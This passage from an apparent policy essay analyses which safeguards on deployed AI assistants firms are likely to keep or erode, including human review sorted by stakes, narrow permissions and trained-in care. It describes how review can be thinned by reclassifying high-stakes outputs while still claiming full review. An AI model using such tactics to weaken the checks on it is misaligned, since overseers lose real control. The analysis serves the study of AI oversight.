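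Firms will probably also keep the ability to reverse changes, because it lets them release faster and recover sooner. Narrow permissions are less likely to last, because each one gets in somebody's way. Whoever widens one benefits immediately, while any harm may come much later or to someone else. Restrictions that rarely interrupt work, such as a rule that an assistant can't read passwords it doesn't need, are more likely to last.

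A firm under pressure to thin review would probably keep sorting outputs by stakes, but it could reclassify some high-stakes outputs as low-stakes. If the high-stakes share falls from 10% to 5% this way, the firm can still truthfully say that people review every high-stakes output. Any maker that claims this should therefore keep the categories fixed and report how many outputs fall into each.

Care trained into an AI system takes no daily effort from customers, and they can't easily switch it off. But the maker may be tempted to train a system that finishes more tasks and asks fewer questions, because buyers notice those qualities at once and can't easily tell whether a system is careful. So customers may be less likely to remove this safeguard than any other, and slower to notice if it weakens.

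A stated review condition can be dropped too, unless contracts, insurers or regulators hold the maker to it. But publishing it would address one weakness in the two-firm game, where each firm keeps reviewing only if it can see that the other does. If both firms' tool makers published coverage and catch rates, and someone independent checked them, neither firm could thin its review without the other seeing.
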